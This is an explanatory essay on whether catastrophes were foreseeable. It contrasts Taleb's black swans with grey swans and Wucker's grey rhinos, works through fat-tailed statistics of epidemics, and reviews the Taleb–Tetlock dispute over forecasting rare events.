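# Black Swans and Grey Rhinos: Was the Catastrophe Foreseeable?

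## What do "black swan", "white swan" and "grey rhino" mean?

People use the terms "black swan" and "grey rhino" mostly after a catastrophe, when they argue over whether anyone could have seen it coming. A black swan is, roughly, an event of enormous consequence that nothing in experience pointed to. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, made the term famous with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. His term "white swan" means a high-impact event that is bound to happen sooner or later, even if nobody can give the date. The policy analyst Michele Wucker coined "grey rhino" for a danger that is large, probable and in plain view, but that people neglect.

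Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, treats the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a black swan. He argues that if people had found the risk reasonably conceivable on September 10, fighter planes would have been circling above the twin towers, cockpits would have had locked bulletproof doors, and the attack would not have happened. The risk consultancy Aon instead calls the attacks a grey swan, meaning a rare, high-impact event that people know to be possible but whose probability or form they know poorly. Kutler (2021), in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, reports Aon's reasoning that the threat of a large al-Qaeda attack on the United States "was well known". The choice of label affects how we judge officials, because Aon's view implies that they had a warning and should explain how they responded to it, while on Taleb's account it is hard to say which warning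 they should have heeded.

Part of this disagreement is about what the label applies to. Aon is describing a class of event, a large attack by al-Qaeda, while Taleb is describing a specific event, in which hijackers flew airliners into two particular buildings on a particular morning. People can foresee that kind of attack without foreseeing the specific one.

### Taleb's three attributes

Until Europeans reached Australia, they were certain that all swans were white, and a single black swan was enough to prove them wrong. Taleb uses the bird's name for a kind of event with three attributes.

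First, the event is an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past "can convincingly point to its possibility". This is a stronger condition than rarity, because it requires that the observer did not know the event was possible. A terrible hand at cards is rare, but a player who knows the deck can work out the odds of drawing it. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, a later printing of the same prologue, Taleb also calls it a black swan when a highly expected event does not happen.

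Second, the event has an extreme impact. Here the metaphor gives out, as Taleb admits, since the first black swan mattered to few people besides ornithologists. The impact need not be bad. He lists the spread of the internet beside the outbreak of war in 1914, and his larger claim is that a handful of such events accounts for most of what matters in history. (That claim rests on the statistics of "fat tails", in which a few extreme values can dominate a total.)

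Third, people explain the event afterwards so that it looks predictable. Taleb asks readers to imagine how little their understanding of the world on the eve of 1914 would have helped them predict what came next, and warns them not to cheat by using the explanations they learned at school. Taleb (2004) described most of this idea before the book, in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, where he wrote of an outlier that is a surprise by definition and that people then explain until it seems less random than it was.

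The third attribute is odd because it describes what people do after the event rather than the event itself. It also does little to distinguish black swans, because people tell tidy causal stories about disasters they had every reason to expect, too. A convincing explanation afterwards is therefore no evidence of whether the event was foreseeable. That leaves the first attribute as almost the only one that separates black swans from foreseeable disasters.

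### A surprise for the turkey

Whether an event is an outlier depends on the observer. Taleb's standard illustration is a turkey. In the version in *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), a farm feeds the turkey for a thousand days. Each feeding adds to the evidence that humans care about its welfare, and a statistician working for the turkey could report this finding "with increased statistical significance". On day 1,001 the butcher arrives. This surprises the turkey, whose confidence is at its highest just before its death, but not the butcher.

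The turkey's data are accurate and its trend is real, but its record of feedings leaves out the crucial fact of why the farm keeps turkeys. Taleb thinks bankers were in the same position before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A friend of his bought a package of subprime loans, which are mortgages to borrowers with weak credit, after hearing that the trade was safe, based on thirty years of history.

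Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) says that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer: "a Black Swan for the turkey is a White Swan for the butcher". In his other example, September 11 was a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned it. He regards the search for an "objective" black swan, one that would look the same to every observer, as the worst misreading of his idea.

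A group of physicists has tried to build one anyway. De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, score an event by comparing it with the record of earlier events of its kind. From that record they estimate a ceiling, the largest event the underlying process seems able to produce, and then compute a quantity they call blackness:

blackness = (size of the new event − old record) ÷ (estimated ceiling − old record)

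If the new event falls short of the old record, the score is negative and they call the event white. If it breaks the record but stays under the ceiling, the score is between 0 and 1 and the event is grey. An event that scores above 1 is black. Their best example is the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 on March 3, 1974. Earlier air disasters suggested a ceiling of about 200 deaths, but this crash killed 346 people. September 11 is also black by this method, contrary to Aon's verdict. The First World War is black too, but the Second is grey because the first had already shown how deadly a modern war could be. The stock market crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost about 23% in a day, is also grey.

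This measure is useful, but it still depends on what the observer knows. The ceiling for air disasters had jumped because airlines introduced wide-body jets in the late 1960s, which carried about twice as many passengers as older models. Anyone who knew that could have doubled the ceiling without waiting for a crash. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that looking at a system's surroundings, and not only at its past data, sometimes reveals the jump in advance. Their score therefore measures the surprise of an observer who has only the casualty list. The method also gives strange results when that list is short. So few pandemics are on record that one would have to kill more than five billion people to count as a black swan.

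Dependence on the observer is awkward for Taleb too. If an event only has to be surprising to count as a black swan, people can make it one by not looking for warning signs. Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August* proposes that a black swan is an event that seems virtually impossible to people whose experience covers a few years and one country, but is well within the range of what has happened in other countries and centuries. By that definition, the remedy for many black swans would be a longer data set. Taleb's definition is stricter because it requires that nothing in the past pointed to the event, but it doesn't specify how much of the past an observer should know.

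### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used a related set of terms at a Pentagon briefing on February 12, 2002, when answering a question about Iraq and terrorist groups. He distinguished known knowns, the things we know we know; known unknowns, the gaps we are aware of; and unknown unknowns, the gaps we don't know we have. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where one can measure the probabilities of the outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where one can't. Roulette is a risk in this sense, while the chance of surviving a nuclear war with Russia, an example that Kutler takes from the finance professor Andrew Lo, is an uncertainty. Both are known unknowns, so Knight's distinction divides Rumsfeld's second category. With an unknown unknown, nobody has identified the outcome, so there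 is nothing to assign a probability to.

The swans fit onto this scale fairly well. White swans sit near the known end, because people know that the event will come and lack only the date and the details. Grey swans are known unknowns, mostly on the uncertain side of Knight's line. The *Glossary* of Taleb's 2007 book gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples, which one can "somewhat take into account" but not calculate precisely. Black swans are the unknown unknowns, so nobody can list future ones. Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, points out that the French bank Société Générale published a quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks, and that putting an event on such a chart disqualifies it as a black swan.

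Writers use "white swan" in different ways. Aon uses it for an event of reasonable frequency and reasonable impact, while De Marzo and colleagues use it for anything smaller than the existing record. Neither use fits Taleb's, in which a white swan can do as much damage as a black one.

The record of insurers suggests that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters less in practice than whether insurers have thought of a danger at all. Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains his "risk" as the kind that can be insured against and his "uncertainty" as the kind whose probability nobody can know. Yet *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have priced several dangers of very uncertain probability competently and at a profit, including damage to nuclear reactor cores and excess deaths from pandemics. They did not anticipate the scale of coordinated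 terrorism before September 11 or, later, the knock-on effects of COVID-19 on cyber and business-interruption policies. That failure gives Taleb some support over September 11, since insurers make their living by imagining losses and had not imagined that one. It is weaker as a reply to Aon, because counterterrorism officials may have known things that underwriters did not.

### Wucker's grey rhino

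Wucker introduced the grey rhino at the January 2013 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, and developed it in her 2016 book *The Gray Rhino*. In an interview with Siddiqi (2019), *The Very Obviousness of a Problem Makes Us Vulnerable to Ignoring It*, she defines it as the "obvious, probable danger" that people neglect, downplay or ignore, often because it is so big and obvious. The colour is a play on this idea, since "black" and "white" rhinos are all grey, an obvious fact that their names obscure.

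The grey rhino idea grew out of two debt crises. Wucker (2016), in *Move Over, Black Swan*, recalls reporting from Argentina in early 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted. Debt was rising, while output and reserves were falling. She wrote about a proposal circulating on Wall Street for creditors to give up roughly 30% of what Argentina owed them. Bankers called to tell her that everybody thought this had to happen, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. The creditors did nothing and eventually lost more than 70%. Ten years later Greece was heading the same way. This time traders and bankers discussed the problem openly, and in early 2012 private creditors agreed to a large restructuring. Wucker wanted to know why some decision-makers act on a danger they can see and others don't, and she went on to describe stages of response from denial to action. Her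 case is stronger because she reported the Argentine proposal before the default, whereas many stories of ignored warnings rest only on memory.

She needed a new animal because the existing ones didn't fit. The "elephant in the room" is also large and obvious, but the phrase implies that nobody will ever do anything about it, whereas a charging rhino leaves people a choice. She had two complaints about the black swan. People recognize one only in hindsight, so the idea does little to help them decide what to do next. They also use it as a "cop-out", saying that nobody saw the event coming so they can avoid responsibility. She told Jaye (2017) that the black swan had supplied "a very convenient explanation for the financial crisis". In February 2021, after a deep freeze in Texas, she wrote that she had lost count of the crises that people insisted on calling black swans despite plentiful warnings.

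Michele Wucker objects to how people use Taleb's term, and she and Taleb largely agree on that. Her website includes an approving mention of Taleb's refusal to call the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan. She sometimes goes further, as when she told Siddiqi that "Behind nearly every black swan is a crash of gray rhinos" (a crash is a herd of rhinos). Taken strictly, this can't be right, because an event that many visible causes pointed to would fail Taleb's first condition. It makes more sense as a remark about events that people *call* black swans, or about how neglected weaknesses make a real surprise more damaging.

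### Two different questions

To call an event a "black swan" is to make a claim about what an observer could have known beforehand, whereas to call it a "grey rhino" is to say that people knew about the threat and failed to act. "White swan" and "grey swan" also describe how much an observer could have known, and neither term implies that anyone was negligent.

| Label | What people know beforehand | What the label asserts | Example |
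|---|---|---|---|
| Black swan | Nothing they have seen points to the event | They could not have expected it | The butcher's visit, for the turkey |
| Grey swan | It is possible; its odds or form are unclear | They could have allowed for it, roughly | The 1987 stock market crash |
| White swan | It will come; the date is unknown | They could have expected it | The butcher's visit, for the butcher |
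| Grey rhino | It is probable and in plain view | They knew and did not act | Argentina's default in 2001 |

Taleb's argument about September 11 conflates whether people could conceive of the attack with whether they acted to prevent it. He reasons that they can't have found it conceivable, because if they had, they would have prevented it. This follows only if people act on the dangers they can conceive of, and Wucker uses "grey rhino" for the cases where they don't. Taleb himself gives a reason to doubt that people act on such dangers. In the same prologue, he imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked cockpit doors on September 10, 2001. The attack never happens, pilots complain about the inconvenience, and the public throws the legislator out of office. If legislators are punished for prevention, many conceivable dangers will go unaddressed, and we can infer little about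 what anyone knew from the absence of a precaution.

Some events are neither black swans nor grey rhinos. A gigantic meteorite striking the Earth, for example, would be a grey swan. Everybody knows that it could happen, so it doesn't meet Taleb's definition of a black swan, and the chance in any given decade is too small for it to be a grey rhino. Alla Gil, a risk consultant whom Kutler quotes, instead calls it the only real black swan on a global scale.

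Other events are black swans to some people and grey rhinos to others. The financial crisis was a black swan to Taleb's friend, who had thirty years of reassuring data. But in 2006 Taleb had written that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite", and that its large staff of scientists deemed the dangerous events "unlikely". To a regulator who read and believed that warning but did nothing, the crisis would have been a grey rhino. *Mastering Uncertainty (2025)* similarly attributes crashes in general to herding and borrowed money, and it rejects the black swan label for them altogether. Its author's research group warned of trouble before the US property market peaked in 2006.

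Classifying events this way also resolves much of the dispute over September 11. For people working in the towers, it was a black swan, as Taleb holds. For officials who knew that al-Qaeda wanted to mount a large attack and thought it possible but unlikely, it was a grey swan, as Aon holds. If some of them thought an attack probable and did not act, it was a grey rhino for them, but only a record of what they believed at the time could show that.

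## How can a catastrophe be certain to come and still defy prediction?

A white swan, in Taleb's sense, is certain to happen, but nobody can say when. For many catastrophes, nobody can predict the size either. Past epidemics are good evidence that another deadly one will come, and statisticians can estimate from them how much rarer very large epidemics are than moderate ones. But nobody can tell from that record whether the next one will kill ten thousand people or fifty million.

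This gap between knowing a danger and predicting it comes from the statistics of extreme values. It is also why Taleb and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who runs forecasting tournaments, disagree about how much skilled forecasters can help with catastrophes.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme values. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the Gaussian or bell curve, extremes become rare so quickly that no single observation changes the total much. In a fat-tailed distribution, extremes stay common enough to dominate totals and averages. Taleb's 2007 book calls the thin-tailed world Mediocristan and the fat-tailed world Extremistan, and illustrates them with a stadium holding a thousand random people. Adding the heaviest person on Earth would hardly change the crowd's total weight, but adding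 the richest would mean that one person owned nearly all the wealth in the stadium.

One way to see the difference is to double a threshold and ask how much rarer the event becomes. A Gaussian variable exceeds its average by more than five standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread) about once in 3.5 million observations. It exceeds its average by more than ten about once in 10²³ observations, which makes the larger event roughly 40 million billion times rarer. Many fat-tailed variables instead follow a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution:

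P(X > x) = (L ÷ x)^α

Here X is the size of the event, L is the smallest size the law covers, and α is the tail index. A lower α means a fatter tail. Doubling the threshold x divides the probability by 2^α. If α is 1.5, the probability falls by a factor of about 2.8, whether the threshold goes from one thousand deaths to two thousand or from ten million to twenty million. So an analyst who fits a Gaussian to a fat-tailed danger will dismiss an uncommon event as impossible.

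Fat tails also mean that there is no typical disaster. Gaussian values above five standard deviations average about 5.2, so anyone who knows that a value has passed that threshold knows roughly how large it is. With a Pareto tail and α = 1.5, events above a threshold average three times the threshold, however high it is. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, concludes that terms like "collapse" and "disaster" are too indefinite to bet on or insure against with a fixed sum. He compares such a bet to health insurance that pays the same amount to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

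Epidemics are a natural candidate for a fat tail because each infected person can infect several more, whereas a car crash doesn't cause other crashes in the next town. An outbreak that grows at a continuous rate of 10% a day for a hundred days ends up about 22,000 times its original size. At 12% a day it ends up about 163,000 times as large, so a two-point error in the growth rate becomes a sevenfold error in the outcome.

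Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, show how exponential growth can produce a power law. Let r be an outbreak's total growth, so that its final size is X = e^r, and suppose r has an exponential distribution, in which very large values are fairly rare, with P(r > s) = e^(−λs). The final size exceeds x whenever r exceeds log x, which has probability e^(−λ log x) = x^(−λ). This is a power law with tail index λ. In a simulation of a million outbreaks with λ = ½, the values of r looked unremarkable, but a single enormous outbreak dominated the sizes.

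### Why a probability is not an exposure

The narrator of Taleb's 2001 book *Fooled by Randomness* is a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up. The boss then discovers that the trader has bet on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because the trader's profit depends on the size of the market's move as well as its probability. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, a rise is more likely, but the market loses 2.3% on average.

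The same distinction applies to catastrophes. Let P(K) be the probability that a loss exceeds some size K, and let G(K) be the expected loss from events above K, which counts each of them at its full size. To get from one to the other, split every loss above K into two pieces, the first K units and the excess. The first piece contributes K × P(K). For the excess, imagine moving upwards from K one unit at a time. Each further unit at level x adds to the loss only if the loss reaches x, and the probability of that is P(x). Adding up all the levels gives

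G(K) = K·P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

For a Pareto tail with α above 1, the integral comes to K·P(K) ÷ (α − 1). Adding the two terms gives

G(K) = K·P(K) × α ÷ (α − 1).

The last factor shows how badly someone goes wrong by multiplying the probability of a disaster by its minimum size:

| Tail | G(K) as a multiple of K·P(K) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, K at five standard deviations | 1.04 |
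| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 |
| Pareto, α = 1 or less | infinite |

Suppose the chance of an epidemic killing more than a million people is 2% a year. Multiplying 2% by a million gives 20,000 expected deaths a year, but the correct figure is 60,000 if the tail exponent α is 1.5, and 220,000 if α is 1.1. Raising the chance from 2% to 3% increases the estimate by half, while lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 nearly quadruples it. Asking whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people gives no information about α.

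P(K) and G(K) can move in opposite directions. If events above K become rarer but much larger, the probability falls while the expected loss rises. A forecaster could then accurately report that the danger is less likely, even though the public is more exposed to it than before.

None of this matters when the outcome really is yes or no, because the probability is then the only thing to estimate. Taleb's examples include an election result and whether a single patient survives.

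### Twenty-five centuries of epidemics

Epidemics show how fat the tail of a real danger can be. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (*Nature Physics*, 2020), Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than a thousand people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Only eight epidemics exceeded the mean. Three of them, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza, account for almost three quarters of all the deaths in the data.

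Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest observations and mostly ignores the rest. Dutch engineers use it to decide how high to build dykes, because dykes have to hold back extreme sea levels, not average ones. The best fit came from the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and it gave a tail parameter, ξ, of 1.62. The tail index, α, is the inverse of ξ, so it is about 0.62. The expected loss is infinite when α is 1 or less, and this estimate is well below 1.

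An infinite expected death toll makes no sense, because a disease can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale before they fit the curve. With H as the world's population (7.7 billion) and L as the lower limit of the data, they replace each death toll Y by

φ(Y) = L − H·log((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)).

Ordinary values barely change, and the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 138.7 million. But a disease that killed half of humanity would go from 3.85 billion deaths to about 5.3 billion, and one that killed everybody would go to infinity. The stretched data therefore have no ceiling, so a power law can validly describe them. After fitting it, Cirillo and Taleb convert the result back to real deaths and get a finite average. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, this "shadow mean" is 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the historical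 sample. The sample average is too low because the record doesn't yet include the rare, even larger epidemics that the curve implies. The expected loss in the formula above is then about a hundred times K·P(K), instead of the infinite multiple in the table.

The data are rough. Cirillo and Taleb took many of the death tolls from popular histories and web lists, including Wikipedia's. To test the result, they made 10,000 copies of the dataset with every figure varied randomly by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with between one and seven epidemics removed. The fitted α stayed below 1. A variation of 20% is modest, though, when estimates for the 1918 influenza run from 17 million to 100 million (they report that their conclusions also hold for the lowest and highest estimates). The fit is also imprecise because it rests on so few events. Given its standard error, α could plausibly be anywhere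 from about 0.47 to 0.91, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might yield a finite mean.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, questions the power law. He reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that the data may be compatible with a power-law tail but are inconclusive. This weakens the claim that the mean is infinite. It does much less to show that epidemics are predictable, because a distribution with a finite mean can also be very skewed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo give the example of a log-normal distribution, which has milder tails than a power law. In their example, 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it.

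A second dataset supports the fat tail. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, which avoided the problem of a ceiling. They too found a power-law tail, with an index of 0.71. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how outbreaks end, so their tail describes epidemics that medicine can't stop.

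Marani and colleagues estimated that, at the rate at which new outbreaks appeared between 2000 and 2019, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 had been by mid-2021 would occur about once every 59 years, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about once every 400 years. If that rate held steady, the chance of at least one COVID-like epidemic would be about 1.7% in any single year, 82% over a century and 97% over two centuries. Someone who predicted every year that no such epidemic would come would be right about 98% of the time but would never give warning of one.

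A danger can be close to certain in the long run even though no one can predict its date or, because the distribution of sizes has a fat tail, how large it will be. The long-run figures are also less reliable than they look, because the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries that Marani and colleagues studied. They estimate that environmental change could triple the current rate within decades.

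### Taleb against the superforecasters

The dispute with Tetlock began with a side remark in another argument. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued in a June 2020 article that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because nobody should have tried to predict a single number.

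Their case rests on the law of large numbers, which says that the average of a sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. If α is 1 or less, there is no true average. If α is a little above 1, a true average exists, but the sample average approaches it very slowly. For a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13, in which roughly 20% of cases account for 80% of the total, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 Gaussian observations. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with α of 2.5 or below as unforecastable in practice.

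They argue that governments should estimate the tail and prepare for the extremes. They also reject the advice to wait for better data, arguing that a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill gets off the plane while it is still on the ground. In passing, they call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess this kind of risk a "masquerade".

That was aimed at Tetlock. His team had won a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which volunteers put probabilities on questions about world affairs. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. The organisers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average scores were 25% to 70% lower than those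 of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that the tournaments were never meant to measure how well people predict rare, extreme events. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and its question writers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They compared dismissing this work because it doesn't cover catastrophes to dismissing a way to improve eyesight by 30% because people still can't spot predators miles away.

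Tetlock and colleagues then argued that Taleb's own approach depends on probabilities he doesn't state. Nobody can take expensive precautions against every imaginable catastrophe. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept this, writing that "there are frivolous risk claims", and they limit their advice to systemic risks that multiply as epidemics do. But critics have described ways that genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause global ruin. Tetlock and colleagues say that anyone who dismisses some of these scenarios and acts on others must judge some of them too improbable to warrant precautions. A mathematical argument about fat tails doesn't establish how improbable a scenario must be before it can be ignored.

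To show what forecasting skill is worth here, they borrowed a tool from signal detection theory, which deals with telling real signals from noise. Anyone who issues warnings has to choose how readily to issue them. A lower bar catches more of the real threats and also sets off more false alarms, and skill improves the terms of the trade. They drew illustrative curves, based roughly on the accuracy of tournament forecasters:

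| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

To catch 84% of real threats, even superforecasters must accept a false-alarm rate of 50%, meaning that half of harmless cases set off a warning. The threshold for issuing a warning is a value judgment, which Tetlock and colleagues leave to policymakers.

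Both groups would raise more false alarms than the table shows if real threats were rare. If only one in a thousand possible threats were real and forecasters kept the same skill, superforecasters in the middle row would raise about 595 false alarms for each real threat they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 797. The difference of about 200 is useful, but policymakers would still have to act on warnings that are almost always wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the cost of each response compares with the loss it might prevent. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss and is sure to work, it pays for itself on average only when the threat's probability is above one in a thousand, so anyone who takes it on those grounds is assuming the probability is at least that high, even if they never state it.

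Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied with the formula for G(K). They argued that a tournament measures P(K), which is always thin-tailed because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The loss has no such limits, so skill at predicting P(K) "provides no information on" G(K). They also denied that a word like "war" defines an event, since a war can have 200 casualties or a million. Setting an exact threshold helps less than one might expect. Under a power law, the size that an event exceeds with probability P is L × P^(−1/α). For α = 0.62, the value for pandemics, a planner who prepares for the one-in-a-hundred event instead of the one-in-two-hundred event will underestimate the size needed by a factor of three. With a larger error in the probability, the expected error in the size can be infinite.

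They ended by asking whether any practical decision would change if forecasters refined their estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

Taleb and his co-authors are right that the probability P(K) doesn't determine the expected loss G(K), but the claim that it gives "no information" goes too far. For any given tail index, G(K) is proportional to P(K), so a forecaster who correctly doubles the estimated probability also doubles the expected loss. Going from 15% to 17% would raise the expected loss by about 13%, which may well change nothing. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a president who, in autumn 2019, raises the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, which would raise the expected loss tenfold.

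The objection about undefined events is also easier to answer than it looks. Tournament organizers can ask for the probability of more than 100,000 deaths, then more than a million, then more than ten million. Under a power law, each probability should be smaller than the last by a factor of 10^α, so the answers would show how heavy a tail the forecasters expect. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of catastrophes should cover the whole distribution, and that scoring rules should penalize anyone who calls a real danger practically impossible.

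Taleb's side doesn't answer the point about unstated probabilities. It hardly needs to for epidemics, because extreme value theory derives probabilities from the historical record rather than from anyone's opinion. But a danger with no record has no tail to fit, so the decision to take it seriously has to rest on a judgment about how plausible its mechanism is.

Tetlock and colleagues make the larger concession, accepting that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before that happens. Taleb's side concedes that forecasting tournaments suit yes-or-no questions with plenty of data, and gives sports and elections as examples.

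### How well do people judge small probabilities?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) presents the largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything.

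They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 110%. Spending about two minutes reading how earlier groups had gone wrong reduced the officials' overconfidence, at least for the length of a survey. Those who did so first had a better average Brier score, 0.274 against 0.291 for those who hadn't.

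Friedman's study doesn't cover rare catastrophes. Most of the questions concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, on matters like whether Liz Truss would become Britain's prime minister. The most relevant evidence is from a test with verbal answers, in which statements that officials gave a "remote chance" proved true 12% of the time. That figure can't be applied to pandemics or wars, because survey statements are true far more often than possible catastrophes occur. It does suggest that officials use "remote" for a wide range of probabilities, and differences within that range matter a great deal under a fat tail.

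Friedman also helped produce earlier evidence more favorable to forecasters. He and his co-authors tested how much accuracy is lost by rounding forecasters' numbers, and he told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most for "very small probabilities". His example was the difference between 5% and 2%. Both probabilities are low for a forecasting tournament but far above the chance of many catastrophes in a given year.

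Tournament scores are a poor guide to how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin-flips scores about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. A tournament that selects forecasters by average score may therefore pass over those who are good at predicting rare events.

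Tetlock's side has tried to close the gap. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes training people in simulated worlds to judge probabilities below 1%, and having forecasters track early-warning signs whose outcomes will be known within a few years. It also proposes having teams of top forecasters predict each other's long-range forecasts, so that they get feedback within days instead of decades. But two teams can agree closely and both be wrong, and the paper treats such scores only as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

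A tournament on threats to humanity followed in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed its views much over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with "rare or unprecedented events".

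When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. A single surprise can't show that 2.3% was a bad estimate, but on four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of only 9.7%.

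The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long-run dangers were all close to zero, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one view over another. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports a similar pattern for a more specific catastrophe, a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate of its probability was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The forecasters had also predicted the result of a laboratory trial, and those who predicted it well gave much the same range of answers about the outbreak as those who didn't.

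## Why do people neglect threats they can see?

A good forecast prevents a disaster only if somebody acts on it, and Wucker's work on grey rhinos examines why people often don't. In a passage of her book quoted in Porchlight Books' *The Gray Rhino*, she writes that the problem is "not weak signals but weak responses to signals". She blames both human psychology and incentives that reward inaction. The best evidence about incentives comes from an earlier study of American elections.

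### From denial to action

Wucker divides the typical response to a grey rhino into five stages: denial, muddling, diagnosing, panic and action. She likens them to the stages of grief, according to CFA Institute's *Is Your Gray Rhino Plan in Place?* (2017), a report on one of her talks. People who go through all five stages act only when the danger is imminent, and by then acting costs far more than it would have earlier.

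She doesn't tie every piece of advice to a stage, but most of it fits one. The obstacles in this table come mainly from Investing by the Books' *The Gray Rhino* (2018), a review by Mats Larsson, and most of the advice comes from her interview with Jaye (2017), *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*

| Stage | What delays a response | What Wucker advises |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Optimism, groupthink, dislike of bad news | Name the threat aloud; keep advisers who will say unwelcome things |
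| Muddling | Acting costs money this year, while delay costs money later | Work out the cost of doing nothing; find out who has the power to act |
| Diagnosing | Analysis becomes a reason to wait | Set a goal; rank threats by speed, damage and ease of solution |
| Panic | People freeze, then decide in haste | Follow rules and priorities set in calmer times |
| Action | Fear of blame for a wrong move | Make an imperfect move early, then measure and adjust |

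Larsson thinks the advice about panic is her best. An organisation sets up warnings that escalate as a threat grows, and each level triggers a response that people agreed on while they were calm. For example, a company might decide to stop paying dividends once its debt passes a certain level, so that nobody has to argue for it during a crisis. Larsson adds that building such a system from past experience isn't always easy.

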